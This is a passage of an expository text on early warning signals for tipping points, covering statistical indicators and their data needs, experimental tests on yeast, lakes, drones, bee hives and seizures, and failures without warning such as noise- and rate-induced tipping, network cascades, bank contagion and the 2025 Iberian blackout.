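*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that autocorrelation and variance show similar trends. This rules out the simplest false alarm, in which the shocks grow stronger and raise only the variance. Other false alarms remain possible, because both indicators can rise in a purely linear system, which has no tipping point, if the shocks are correlated and their statistical properties change over time.

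### How much data a signal needs

The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n measurements is approximately √((1 − ρ²)/n). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) use this formula in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* to work out how long a record must be. Suppose the benefits office measures the quality of checking once a month, and an analyst compares two separate 50-month windows, one at a = 0 and the other at a = −0.30. The true autocorrelations are 0.14 and 0.43, and the standard errors of their estimates are 0.140 and 0.128. The standard error of the difference is √(0.140² + 0.128²), or 0.19. The true rise of 0.29 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the analyst could easily miss it or put it down to chance.

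With 500 records in each window, the same rise is about 4.8 standard errors, which is easy to detect. But 500 monthly records take almost 42 years to collect, and the comparison needs two such windows. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the 5 per cent level requires about 170 records in each window, or 14 years of monthly data. Few organisations keep the same software, staff and definition of quality for that long.

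Measuring more often helps only up to a point. If the office measured ten times as often over the same 50 months, the rise would be about 3.2 standard errors. Even continuous and perfectly accurate measurement would give only about 3.4, because each new record would mostly repeat the one before it.

Waiting for a stronger signal is risky. With only 50 records per window, the rise in lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.14 at a = 0 to 0.83 at a = −0.38 is about 4.3 standard errors, but by then a has covered almost 99 per cent of the distance to the tipping point.

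The variance rises more clearly, by a little over two standard errors between a = 0 and a = −0.30 with 50 records per window. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen accordingly conclude that variance is the more reliable indicator, while Dakos's thesis concludes that autocorrelation is more robust. These conclusions are compatible, because variance needs less data if the strength of the shocks stays constant but misleads if it changes. If the shocks became 53 per cent stronger at a = 0, the variance would rise as much as it would in moving to a = −0.30, but resilience would not fall and the autocorrelation would stay at 0.14. For an office whose workload may become more erratic for many reasons, autocorrelation is the safer indicator, though it takes longer to show a clear change.

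Even a long record may leave little time to respond. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied Atlantic sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 and modelled a 110-year approach to the tipping point. With a 50-year window, they could detect a rise in variance only once conditions had moved more than halfway to the tipping point, about 47 years before reaching it. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that stage would have required a window of about 75 years. Each result describes the midpoint of its window, so the 50-year result would be available 25 years later, about 22 years before the tipping point. Random shocks could tip the system sooner.

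Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that the Atlantic circulation would most likely reach its threshold around 2057, with a 95 per cent interval from 2034 to 2128. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold bifurcation at a steady rate, and described the conditions for early warning as only "marginally fulfilled".

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that fitting an explicit model of the system can reduce these errors. However, fitting such a model requires knowledge of the system, which generic signals were meant to work without.

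### Skewness and flickering

Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, is one warning signal that does not depend on slower recovery. In the cubic equation at a = −0.30, a system 0.2 above its upper equilibrium moves back at a rate of 0.27, but a system 0.2 below it moves back at only 0.085. The system therefore spends more time on the side nearer the edge of the basin, and a graph of its values develops a longer tail there. An analyst would need to know which side the edge is on, because skewness rises in some systems and falls in others. In Dakos and colleagues' simulated grazing data, the trend in skewness was not significant (P = 0.8).

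Flickering occurs when shocks are strong enough to push a system into another basin and back again before it moves there for good. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) class it among the signals that do not depend on slowing down. Flickering usually raises the variance, but the variance can later fall. In a second simulation from the 2012 guide, lasting 10,000 steps, visits to the overgrazed state became more frequent from about step 2,000. The standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then fell, because by then the system spent most of its time in the overgrazed state. Anyone relying on rising variance as a warning would have mistaken this fall for an improvement. A histogram of the values would have been more informative because it would have shown a separate peak for each state.

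### Signals from many places at once

Spatial indicators compare many places at one time, so they may need far fewer repeated measurements. If recovery is slowing in every office of a national benefits service, chance differences between offices should grow. But offices differ anyway. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected variance between the parts of a network is the sum of two terms, one from permanent differences in their normal states and the other from fluctuations.

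Suppose each office fluctuates independently according to the cubic equation with s = 0.1, and the offices' normal levels of care have a standard deviation of 0.2. These permanent differences contribute 0.04 to the variance. Fluctuations contribute 0.0025 at a = 0 and 0.0058 at a = −0.30. The fluctuation term more than doubles, but the total rises by only about 8 per cent. If a new national procedure, for example, narrowed the permanent differences at the same time, the total could fall.

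Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, propose subtracting each part's earlier baseline before calculating the variance. They simulated 40 networks under ten combinations of model and changing condition. When weakening links between the parts drove the system towards tipping, a test for an accelerating rise in the raw variance succeeded in at most 20 per cent of networks. With baselines subtracted, the test succeeded in at least 85 per cent of networks for eight of the ten combinations, and in 60 per cent for the worst. The method still performed well with up to 80 per cent of the parts unobserved.

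Spatial variance mainly needs a baseline from a time when the system was far from tipping. A service that began measuring only after its staff became worried would not have one. Spatial variance also misses any fluctuation that moves all the parts together, such as every office becoming less careful in the same week. Masuda's theory gives less support to the other common spatial indicators, spatial skewness and Moran's I (which measures how similar neighbours are), because near the tipping point they may rise or fall depending on the network.

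Choosing carefully which parts of a system to watch can reduce the amount of monitoring needed. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of oscillators that begin to move in step as the links between them strengthen. A few well-chosen oscillators, such as 4 out of 100, gave signals nearly as good as the full set. Choosing them at random or by their number of links worked less well. However, to find the best ones, Kato and Masuda first had to observe every oscillator for a time.

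### Classifiers and forecasts

Researchers can also train a deep-learning classifier on many simulated records, only some of which end in tipping, so that it learns to tell the two kinds apart. It can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss, and sometimes gives earlier warnings with fewer errors. However, Du Plessis and colleagues report that such classifiers remain prone to false alarms on records unlike their training data. Some also assign tipping a probability of 1 well before it happens, and it is unclear what that means when future conditions could still change. Training a classifier for the benefits office would require realistic simulated offices, including many that never collapse.

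A rising indicator does not by itself give a date, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had to assume a fold to estimate one. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a warning must state a period, because nobody can show that "this system will tip one day" is false. One way to estimate a date is to extend the trend in k to zero, but how to do this depends on the type of tipping point. If conditions change steadily, k² falls in a straight line near a fold, while k itself falls in a straight line near a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillation.

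Suppose an analyst knows that k is 2 at a = 0 and 0.86 at a = −0.30. A straight line through the two values of k² reaches zero at a = −0.367, slightly before the true threshold of −0.385. A line through the values of k reaches zero at −0.52, so an analyst who assumed a Hopf bifurcation would greatly overestimate the remaining distance to the threshold. In practice, the type of bifurcation can be uncertain. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that several simple models of the Atlantic circulation can lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, although studies that report warning signals there assume a fold. Lohmann adds that slowing down does not show which state comes next, and simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have found several possible states.

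*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) presents TIPMOC, a method that does not require the analyst to choose the type of tipping point in advance. Theory predicts that the variance near a tipping point grows in proportion to 1/d^γ, where d is the remaining distance. The exponent γ is 0.5 for a fold and 1 for several other types, including the Hopf bifurcation. After each new variance, TIPMOC fits both this curve and a straight line to all the variances so far. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better than the line three times in a row, after a penalty for the curve's extra parameters. The forecast tipping point is the value at which the fitted curve becomes infinite.

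TIPMOC applies a stricter test than Kendall's tau, which can be close to 1 when the variance is merely drifting upwards. It raised an alarm before the tipping point in all 100 simulated approaches to a fold. In one run, the true threshold was 3.079 on the scale of the changing condition. TIPMOC raised the alarm at 2.702 and forecast a threshold of 3.185.

The forecasts varied considerably from run to run and were least accurate when the alarm came earliest. When TIPMOC detected the approach before 2.4, it placed the tipping point well below its true value. The simulations also supplied plenty of data, with 100 measurements of the system at each of up to 50 known values of the changing condition, taken after the system had settled. Masuda notes that the method can use overlapping windows from a continuous record instead, but the analyst still needs to know how much conditions have changed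 between windows. Because TIPMOC uses only the variance, shocks that grew stronger at an accelerating rate could also produce a false alarm.

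## Tests of the warning signals in ecosystems, machines and people

In a simulation, researchers know where the tipping point is and can collect as much data as they like. Tests on real systems have to show that the signals also appear without those advantages, and that they distinguish systems about to fail from those that are not. The signals have worked best in experiments where researchers controlled how the system approached failure and measured it closely.

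### Yeast and a lake

Budding yeast breaks down sucrose outside the cell, so each cell lives partly on sugar that its neighbours have released. Cells at moderate density multiply about 40 per cent faster than cells at low density, and under harsh conditions a population that becomes too sparse dies out. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, used this dependence on density to create a tipping point in the laboratory. Every day they moved a small fraction of each population, for example one part in 750, to fresh food and discarded the rest. Raising the dilution factor, which meant moving a smaller fraction, had the same effect as raising the death rate.

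They first mapped the tipping point by starting populations at many densities under eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, the populations always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, those that started above a critical density settled at a stable density, and the others died out. At higher factors, all of them died out. As the factor rose, the stable and critical densities moved closer together, like the upper state and the edge of its basin in the cubic equation. Populations at low dilution factors recovered from a one-day dose of salt, while those at higher factors died out, which confirmed that resilience was shrinking.

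Dai and colleagues then followed at least 46 settled populations for five days and compared their fluctuations across dilution factors. Closer to the tipping point, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, and the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. Variation began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, but the correlation time rose markedly only above 1,200. Skewness showed no systematic change, though simulations suggested that the sample was too small to reveal one. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* later reproduced these results from the same data, which checks the calculations but adds no new experimental evidence.

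Boettiger and colleagues count this experiment among the best demonstrations that a living system can have a fold and give reliable warning of it. But each population lived at a constant dilution factor, and the signal came from comparing dozens of populations. A fishery manager would have to detect a trend in a single population as its conditions worsened, which this experiment did not require.

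Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, came closer to that situation by changing the food web of a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 12 more bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass produced about 1,300 young. As the bass ate the small fish or drove them into the shallows, the lake came to resemble a nearby comparison lake where bass already dominated. For three summers, sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, an indicator of the amount of algae, every five minutes.

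In the summer of 2009, the recovery rate estimated from the first lake's chlorophyll stayed close to zero for more than three weeks, and its variance rose far above that of the comparison lake. The food web did not finish changing until about August 2010. Both lakes had the same weather, so weather probably did not cause the signals.

Carpenter and colleagues measured the lead time of more than a year to the end of the transition, so the warning came later in the process than that figure suggests. The young bass appeared in the same summer as the first strong signals, so the food web was already reorganising. The experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change at that point. The researchers had also designed it to make detection as easy as possible, with a slow and known cause, frequent measurements and a comparison lake.

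Ordinary records of lakes and other ecosystems rarely offer all of this. In their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Burthe and co-authors as an example of work that looked for warning signals in real data and reported failure. Most lakes are also under more than one stress, and the review cites a laboratory experiment in which two stresses acting together gave contradictory signals, although each alone would have produced a similar pattern.

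### Damaged drones

A drone's control software corrects its flight many times a second, which can hide damage until control suddenly fails. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, tested whether autocorrelation reveals the danger before that happens. They cut the tips off the propeller blades of a small four-rotor drone. The drone consistently lost control when about 30 per cent of a blade was missing, and occasionally did so at 15 per cent in demanding conditions. They flew it 247 times with 0, 10 or 15 per cent damage, in wind or still air, and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of the rotor speeds.

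The probability that a damaged drone showed higher autocorrelation than an undamaged one was 0.59 at 10 per cent damage and 0.76 at 15 per cent, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At 10 per cent damage the drone still followed its course closely, so autocorrelation gave some evidence of damage that its performance did not. But anyone who used autocorrelation to tell one such flight from one healthy flight would pick the wrong drone about 41 times in 100.

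The indicator also responded to unintended weaknesses. Damage to a rear rotor raised autocorrelation more than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sits towards the back and makes the rear rotors work harder. Autocorrelation also rose with damage on a second drone, whose software tolerated up to 55 per cent damage in hovering flight.

A rise in autocorrelation does not show how far the drone is from losing control or what is wrong with it. It also means little without a record of the same drone in good condition. If the drone was already close to instability when its owner recorded that baseline, it could crash before the indicator changed noticeably. Because van Beers and colleagues compared flights at fixed levels of damage, their experiment did not measure lead time.

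The follow-up *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) explains how to choose the settings. The engineer first identifies a frequency below which the controller makes its normal corrections. The window for removing trends should contain no more measurements than the number taken per second divided by four times that frequency, and the window for autocorrelation should be at least eight times as long. For a simulated drone measured 250 times a second, with a frequency of about 20 per second, this gives windows of 3 and 24 measurements. The engineer can therefore choose the settings from the machine's design before anything fails.

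The follow-up applied this rule to a simulated pendulum that a moving cart has to keep upright. The researchers varied the force that tips the pendulum over and ran 100 simulations at each strength. The average error in the pendulum's angle was about the same at twice the normal force as at half, but the median autocorrelation rose from 0.73 to 0.79. At three times the normal force, the pendulum fell in 98 of the 100 runs.

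Flights with a real drone were less reassuring. When damage reduced one rotor's thrust by about 14.5 per cent, hovering flights showed no apparent difference from those of a healthy drone. Autocorrelation rose only when the drone flew figures of eight. At a loss of 21.5 per cent, the problem was detectable during hovering, and all five figure-of-eight flights involved a crash or an uncontrolled climb. These results are tentative because there were only five flights for each combination of damage and flight pattern, but they suggest that measurements taken in easy conditions can miss moderate damage. Similarly, a benefits office that measured the quality of its checking only in quiet weeks might miss a moderate decline.

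### Honeybee colonies and three requirements

Beekeepers would benefit from a warning that a colony is about to collapse, and a hive thermometer is a cheap way to look for one. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues examined this idea in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (November 2026). They distinguish three requirements. Dynamical plausibility means the system can undergo a kind of transition that slowing down should precede. Detectability means the available measurements can reveal the slowing, given how often and for how long people measure, how noisy the data are, and how closely the measured quantity follows the one that matters. Predictive utility means the signal gives specific and timely information about a coming transition, beyond what ordinary changes in the system already show.

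Bee colonies met the first requirement, at least in theory. In three models, a colony's population shrinks as foragers die faster, and reaches zero at a critical death rate. This smooth decline to zero is a transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold, but recovery slows before both.

Detecting the signals was a much greater problem. With a year of simulated data, neither variance nor autocorrelation gave a lasting, statistically significant signal, however often the researchers sampled. Significant signals needed about 1,600 days of data at each of ten death rates. The parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and its associated virus can destroy a colony within one or two years, before that much data could be collected.

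To test how well the warning signals predict collapse, Proverbio and colleagues used records from ten beehives in northern Italy in 2018. Beekeepers had treated five of the colonies against the mite, and all five survived. Four of the five untreated colonies collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

The researchers scored each indicator by the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* had recommended such curves because they show how many false alarms an analyst must accept to miss fewer collapses. The area equals the probability that the indicator ranks a failing case above a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The drone results use the same scale.

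| Trend used as a warning | Daily average temperatures | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in bee colonies that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in colonies that survived. In the daily data, rising variance was, if anything, a sign of survival. The best indicator was mean temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, but even it was of little practical use. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that worked best on these same hives, and with the 20-minute readings the alarm still went off in all ten, including those that survived.

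One problem was that temperature is a poor substitute for the number of bees. In some hives it stayed steady while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony held its size or grew. Temperature patterns also changed in both healthy and infested hives, mostly around mid-October. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, and a larger study that counted the bees directly might do better. This study does show that even when theory predicts a system will slow down and its indicators do rise, they may not help a beekeeper choose which hives to open.

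### Epileptic seizures

Several researchers have proposed that the brain slows down before an epileptic seizure. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, looked for this in 2,056 hours of recordings from 28 patients, who had electrodes inside their skulls in preparation for surgery. The recordings covered about 1,650 places in the brain and 105 seizures.

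The researchers compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before each seizure with their values at other times, leaving out the hour after a seizure began. They repeated the comparison with the seizure times shuffled to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. About one in seven recording sites passed this test, but at most of those the indicators pointed to faster recovery before a seizure. Only two or three patients showed slowing that persisted under further checks, and only at 1 or 2 per cent of recording sites. Using shorter periods before the seizure gave similar results.

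In one patient's recordings, the indicators sometimes rose before a seizure, but they behaved much the same at times far from any seizure. Across patients, much of their variation followed a daily rhythm, such as the cycle of sleep and waking. A researcher looking only at the hours before seizures could easily mistake part of that rhythm for a warning. In 2020, Maturana and co-authors proposed slowing down as a marker of susceptibility to seizures, and the question is still disputed. But the findings of Wilkat and colleagues are strong evidence against using these two indicators to predict when a seizure will come.

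### What the published studies add up to

Results across the literature as a whole look far more favourable. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues screened 887 publications and found 229 that applied a warning signal to real data. Of these, 67.8 per cent reported a positive result, 24.7 per cent a mixed one, 4.8 per cent an inconclusive one and only 3.4 per cent a negative one. Twelve per cent of the papers came from the social sciences, and none of those reported a negative result.

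The review counted a result as positive if the paper identified a warning, whether or not the same warning appeared in systems that did not tip, so these figures do not mean that the signals predict two out of three tipping points. Dakos and colleagues point out that many of the systems were simple or controlled in a laboratory, and that most studies looked back at transitions the researchers already knew about. Journals also tend to prefer positive results.

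The choice of indicators is another reason for caution. The papers used 65 indicators, 44 of them only once. Rarely used indicators tended to have positive results, while variance and autocorrelation had results of every kind. Dakos and colleagues suggest that some indicators succeed because researchers designed them for a particular system. Indicators that fail on their first dataset may also rarely be published.

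Dakos and colleagues see more immediate value in using the signals to compare similar ecosystems. A map of which forests recover most slowly could help a government decide where to act first without predicting when a forest will tip.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Looking back at known collapses leads to a statistical error called the prosecutor's fallacy. In a California trial in the 1960s, a mathematics instructor calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a man who matched. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because this figure was not the chance that a person who matched was innocent. In a large population, several innocent people may match.

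*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that tests on historical collapses invite this fallacy. Such tests can show how often a signal came before a collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows the signal. Suppose autocorrelation rises in 80 per cent of the systems that collapse and in 80 per cent of those that survive. The rise then doesn't help predict collapse, but a study of collapsed systems alone would report that the signal worked 80 per cent of the time.

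Studying only systems that collapsed can also make false signals more common. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no population was losing resilience or approaching a tipping point. In 266 runs, the population still died out because of chance variation in births and deaths. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to show a rising trend before these collapses than in runs not selected for collapse.

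A healthy population can cross the threshold only through a quick run of bad luck. During that run, each value is close to the one before it and far from the long-term average. Autocorrelation and variance therefore rise, even though the population would recover from a small disturbance as quickly as ever.

The signal was misleading even though these populations did collapse. When it appeared, each population was still being pulled strongly back towards its normal size, and collapse remained unlikely. Boettiger and Hastings add in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) that any unusually large departure from normal size can produce the same pattern, whether or not it ends in collapse.

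Boettiger and Hastings found that fitting an explicit model of an approaching fold gave no false signals in the 266 cases, although they do not consider the method immune to the problem. Experiments with replicates, such as the yeast and drone experiments, avoid this problem because researchers analyse every case, including those that survive.

### Students who stopped practising

In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.67 million attempts at problems by 9,401 students who used an online mathematics programme. For each student they tracked six indicators, including autocorrelation and standard deviation. They recorded a warning when an indicator was more than two standard deviations from its earlier average, in the expected direction, at least twice in a row. By this rule, 88.2 per cent of the students showed a warning,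 and Saqr and colleagues conclude that critical slowing down occurs in education.

The data do not support that conclusion. Saqr and colleagues describe the sample as students who dropped out before completing their practice, and they did not apply the rule to students who carried on, for comparison. The rule checks several indicators over an average of 178 problems per student, so it might flag a similar share of students who never dropped out, just by chance.

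The timing of the warnings is weaker evidence than it first appears. Saqr and colleagues emphasise that 77.7 per cent came in the second half of a student's record. But the method can't produce warnings until a student has done about 50 problems, more than a quarter of an average record, so about 70 per cent would fall in the second half even if warnings were spread evenly over the rest. The final quarter also had slightly fewer warnings than the third quarter, although slowing should be strongest just before the end.

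The study discusses possible false alarms in about 14.5 per cent of students, who had warnings only in the first half of their records "without subsequently dropping out". This contradicts the study's description of its sample. Saqr and colleagues argue that most of these warnings were real, because the average scores of 77.8 per cent of these students later changed by at least 25 per cent. The scores improved in 58.9 per cent of cases and declined in the rest. Counting dropout, improvement and decline all as successes leaves few outcomes that could show a warning to be false.

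A 25 per cent change is also very small on this scale, because the scores measure how far a student is above or below the average for each problem, and many are close to zero. A move from −0.02 to 0.02 is a change of 200 per cent, although individual attempts typically vary by about 0.3. Only 29.2 per cent of the changes were statistically significant. A better test would apply the same rule to students who kept practising, using records of the same length, and check whether clearly fewer than 88 per cent of them triggered a warning.

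## Shocks, rapid change and cascades that give no such warning

Even a perfect detector of slowing recovery would miss some failures, because recovery doesn't always slow before a system fails. *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions* (Lehnertz, 2024) lists three routes to a transition besides a bifurcation: random noise, change that is too fast, and a single large shock. A failure can also spread to a healthy system from others it is connected to.

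### Escape by chance

Keep a at 0 in the cubic equation and add random shocks of strength s:

dx = (x − x³) dt + s dW

The upper state never weakens here, since its recovery rate stays at 2 and the edge of its basin stays at 0. But occasionally several shocks in quick succession push x the same way, and eventually such a run carries it past the edge. *Tipping points in open systems* calls this noise-induced tipping.

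The expected wait depends on how hard it is to climb out. Picture x as a ball in a landscape whose height is x⁴/4 − x²/2. The upper state is a valley floor at a height of −0.25 and the edge of the basin is a ridge at 0, so the climb, H, is 0.25. When shocks are small, Kramers' formula, a standard result from the physics of chemical reactions, gives the expected time before the system moves to the other valley:

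T ≈ 2π/√(ku) × e^(2H/s²)

Here k, the recovery rate at the valley floor, is 2, and u, the rate at which the ball rolls away from the ridge, is 1. The formula becomes T ≈ 4.44 × e^(0.5/s²).

| Strength of shocks, s | Expected time to escape | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 1,200,000 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | about 1,150 | 0.14 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | about 100 | 0.14 | 0.040 |

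If a unit of time is a month, careful checking in the benefits office is expected to last about 96 years when s is 0.3, but only about 8 years when s is 0.4. Autocorrelation does not change, because recovery is as fast as before. The variance rises, but an analyst who trusts a rise in variance only when autocorrelation also rises would wrongly dismiss it as a false alarm.

If s has always been 0.4, there is no trend to detect, and the chance of escape in the next ten months is about one in ten no matter how long the office has lasted.

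Noise can also make a system tip long before a slow driver reaches its threshold. With s at 0.2, lowering a from 0 to −0.20 cuts the expected time to escape from about 1.2 million units to about 350, while the autocorrelation rises only from 0.14 to 0.27. That rise is so small that someone waiting for a clear signal would probably see the collapse first.

In some models the usual indicators stay flat or move the wrong way. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain of three species whose numbers fluctuate chaotically. A small increase in environmental noise drives the top predator extinct, but neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes beforehand. In another model, the variance of a prey population falls as predation brings it closer to extinction.

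### Change that is too fast

A system can also fail because conditions change faster than it can follow, even if it could cope with every one of those conditions separately. *Tipping points in open systems* calls this rate-induced tipping and illustrates it with an equation that can be solved exactly:

dx/dt = (x + m)² − c

When c = 1, the system has a stable state at x = −m − 1 and a threshold at x = −m + 1 for any fixed m. Its recovery rate and margin are always 2. Changing m only moves the stable state and the threshold by the same amount, so no fixed value of m is dangerous.

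Now let m rise steadily at rate r, and let y = x + m, which measures where the system is relative to the moving threshold. Then

dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

If r is below 1, y settles at −√(1 − r). At r = 0.5, for example, the system follows its moving stable state at a distance of 0.29. If r is above 1, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the system keeps falling further behind and never recovers. For other values of c, the critical rate is c.

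Anyone who tested this system at a series of fixed values of m would find it equally healthy every time. The recovery rate would also overstate how fast m can safely change. If the pull back towards the stable state stayed proportional to the distance from it, the system could tolerate m changing at a rate of 4, but the pull weakens further out and the true limit is 1. An earlier shock that leaves the system at y = 0.5, halfway between the midpoint and the threshold, lowers the limit to 0.75.

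Rate-induced tipping sometimes gives warning. The recovery rate relative to the moving state is 2√(1 − r), so if r rises slowly towards 1, fluctuations around that state slow down. A sudden jump in r leaves no time for this slowing to appear. If r jumps from 0.5 to 1.2, somebody has about 4.5 units of time to return it to 0.5 before the system can no longer recover.

In the benefits office, m could stand for how far the AI tool's behaviour has moved from the version that caseworkers first learned to check. They might master any version in a few months, but if the supplier changes the tool every few weeks, they could always be looking for the mistakes of an older version. A trial of each version with staff fully trained on it would miss this problem, which comes from having too little time to learn one version before the next arrives.

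### A single large shock

As the cubic equation showed earlier, one large shock can push a healthy system out of its basin, and a record of small fluctuations does not show how far away the basin's edge is. Probing for the edge is risky because, as Lehnertz points out, we may not know in advance how big a "small" perturbation really is.

A shock that is small for a whole system can destroy one part of it, and the damage may then spread. Boettiger and colleagues describe models of dry landscapes in which a collapse of vegetation in one place can spread to its surroundings once rainfall passes a certain value. That value may be far from the one at which any single place would collapse on its own, so the landscape's recovery from disturbances need not slow down first.

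### How connections spread failure

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May showed that stable parts can form an unstable whole. Suppose each of S species would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 if left alone. A proportion C of the possible links between them exist, and the strengths of those links are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A large system of this kind is almost certain to be stable if

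σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left-hand side is above 1. With 100 species and σ = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.95 when a tenth of the possible links exist, and 1.16 when 15 per cent do. Adding links has made the system unstable, although no species has changed.

May's condition assumes random interactions, but food webs and markets have structure that can make them more or less stable than it predicts. The condition applies only to small disturbances near an equilibrium, so it cannot be used to predict how far a failure would spread. A system recovers more slowly from such disturbances as it nears the threshold, unless many links appear at once.

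In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and co-authors studied how failures spread between two networks, motivated by the 2003 blackout in Italy. In their model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other, as a power station might depend on a communications server that itself needs electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected part of its own network. Removing some nodes disables their partners, which cuts off more nodes, and so on.

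A single network whose nodes have an average of four randomly placed links shrinks gradually as nodes are lost, and keeps a large connected part until about 75 per cent of them have gone. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse after one of them loses about 39 per cent of its nodes. At that point, the share of each network that still works drops abruptly from about 31 per cent to almost zero. The decline is gradual if enough nodes can run without a partner in the other network.

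### When connections make crises rarer and larger

Also in 2010, the economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia published a model of contagion between banks that later researchers have often used as a baseline. Each bank divides its lending to other banks equally among its borrowers. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the loan, and it fails if its losses exceed its capital (its assets minus its debts). According to *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), a bank therefore fails when the share of its borrowers that have defaulted exceeds its capital divided by its interbank assets.

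Suppose a bank has a balance sheet of 100, of which 20 is lending to other banks, and capital of 4. Its threshold is 4/20, or 20 per cent. If it has four equal borrowers, each loan is 5, so one default makes the bank fail. With five, each loan is 4, and one default uses up the bank's capital but does not exceed it. A single default therefore makes such a bank fail only if it has fewer than five equal borrowers.

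Now imagine a very large system of such banks, arranged in two ways. In one, banks lend only within pairs, so any default brings down the partner. In the other, each bank lends to twelve others chosen at random. Each loan is then about 1.7, and a bank survives two defaults but not three. If a shock makes some banks fail at the start, the rule leads to these totals:

| Banks that fail at the start | Final total, lending in pairs | Final total, lending to twelve |
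|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4% | 7.8% | nearly 100% |

Spreading loans widely protects banks against small shocks, because no single default matters much, but it also connects the banks to one another. Once more than about 3.1 per cent of banks fail initially, enough others have three failed borrowers for the failures to keep spreading from bank to bank. *Systemic Risk* (2019) describes the same pattern in Gai and Kapadia's results as "robust-yet-fragile", meaning that contagion can be very unlikely but still destroy most of the system when it happens.

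Before the shock, the banks' accounts look the same whether 2 or 4 per cent of the banks are about to fail, and no bank is recovering more slowly from disturbances. The useful information is in the banks' loans and capital, and a supervisor could collect it in advance.

Real banks lend different amounts to different borrowers, so a bank's largest loan relative to its capital is a better indicator for supervisors than its number of borrowers. If one of the twelve borrowers owes 6 of the 20, the loss from its default alone exceeds the lender's capital, and counting borrowers would miss this. A bank whose capital exceeds its total interbank lending cannot fail through this channel, though the model leaves out others, such as the forced selling that can feed a market crash. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) treats many forms of contagion as variations on the same rule, in which each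 institution fails once its neighbours' troubles cross some threshold.

Cascades can also shorten the warning time. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* simulates a slow system that drives a faster one, for example one that moves twenty times as fast. The slow system may show signs of trouble well in advance. But if the fast system tips while the slow one is collapsing, a warning about the fast system is typically possible only during that collapse. People who depend on the fast system would therefore do better to monitor the slow one.

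### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and so raise the voltage. Many generators can absorb it, as can devices called shunt reactors, and this lowers the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the panel's 472-page report, gives this sequence:

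| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From about 9:00 | Voltages vary more than usual |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power oscillates across the peninsula, 0.63 times a second |
| 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates across Europe, 0.2 times a second |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
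| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
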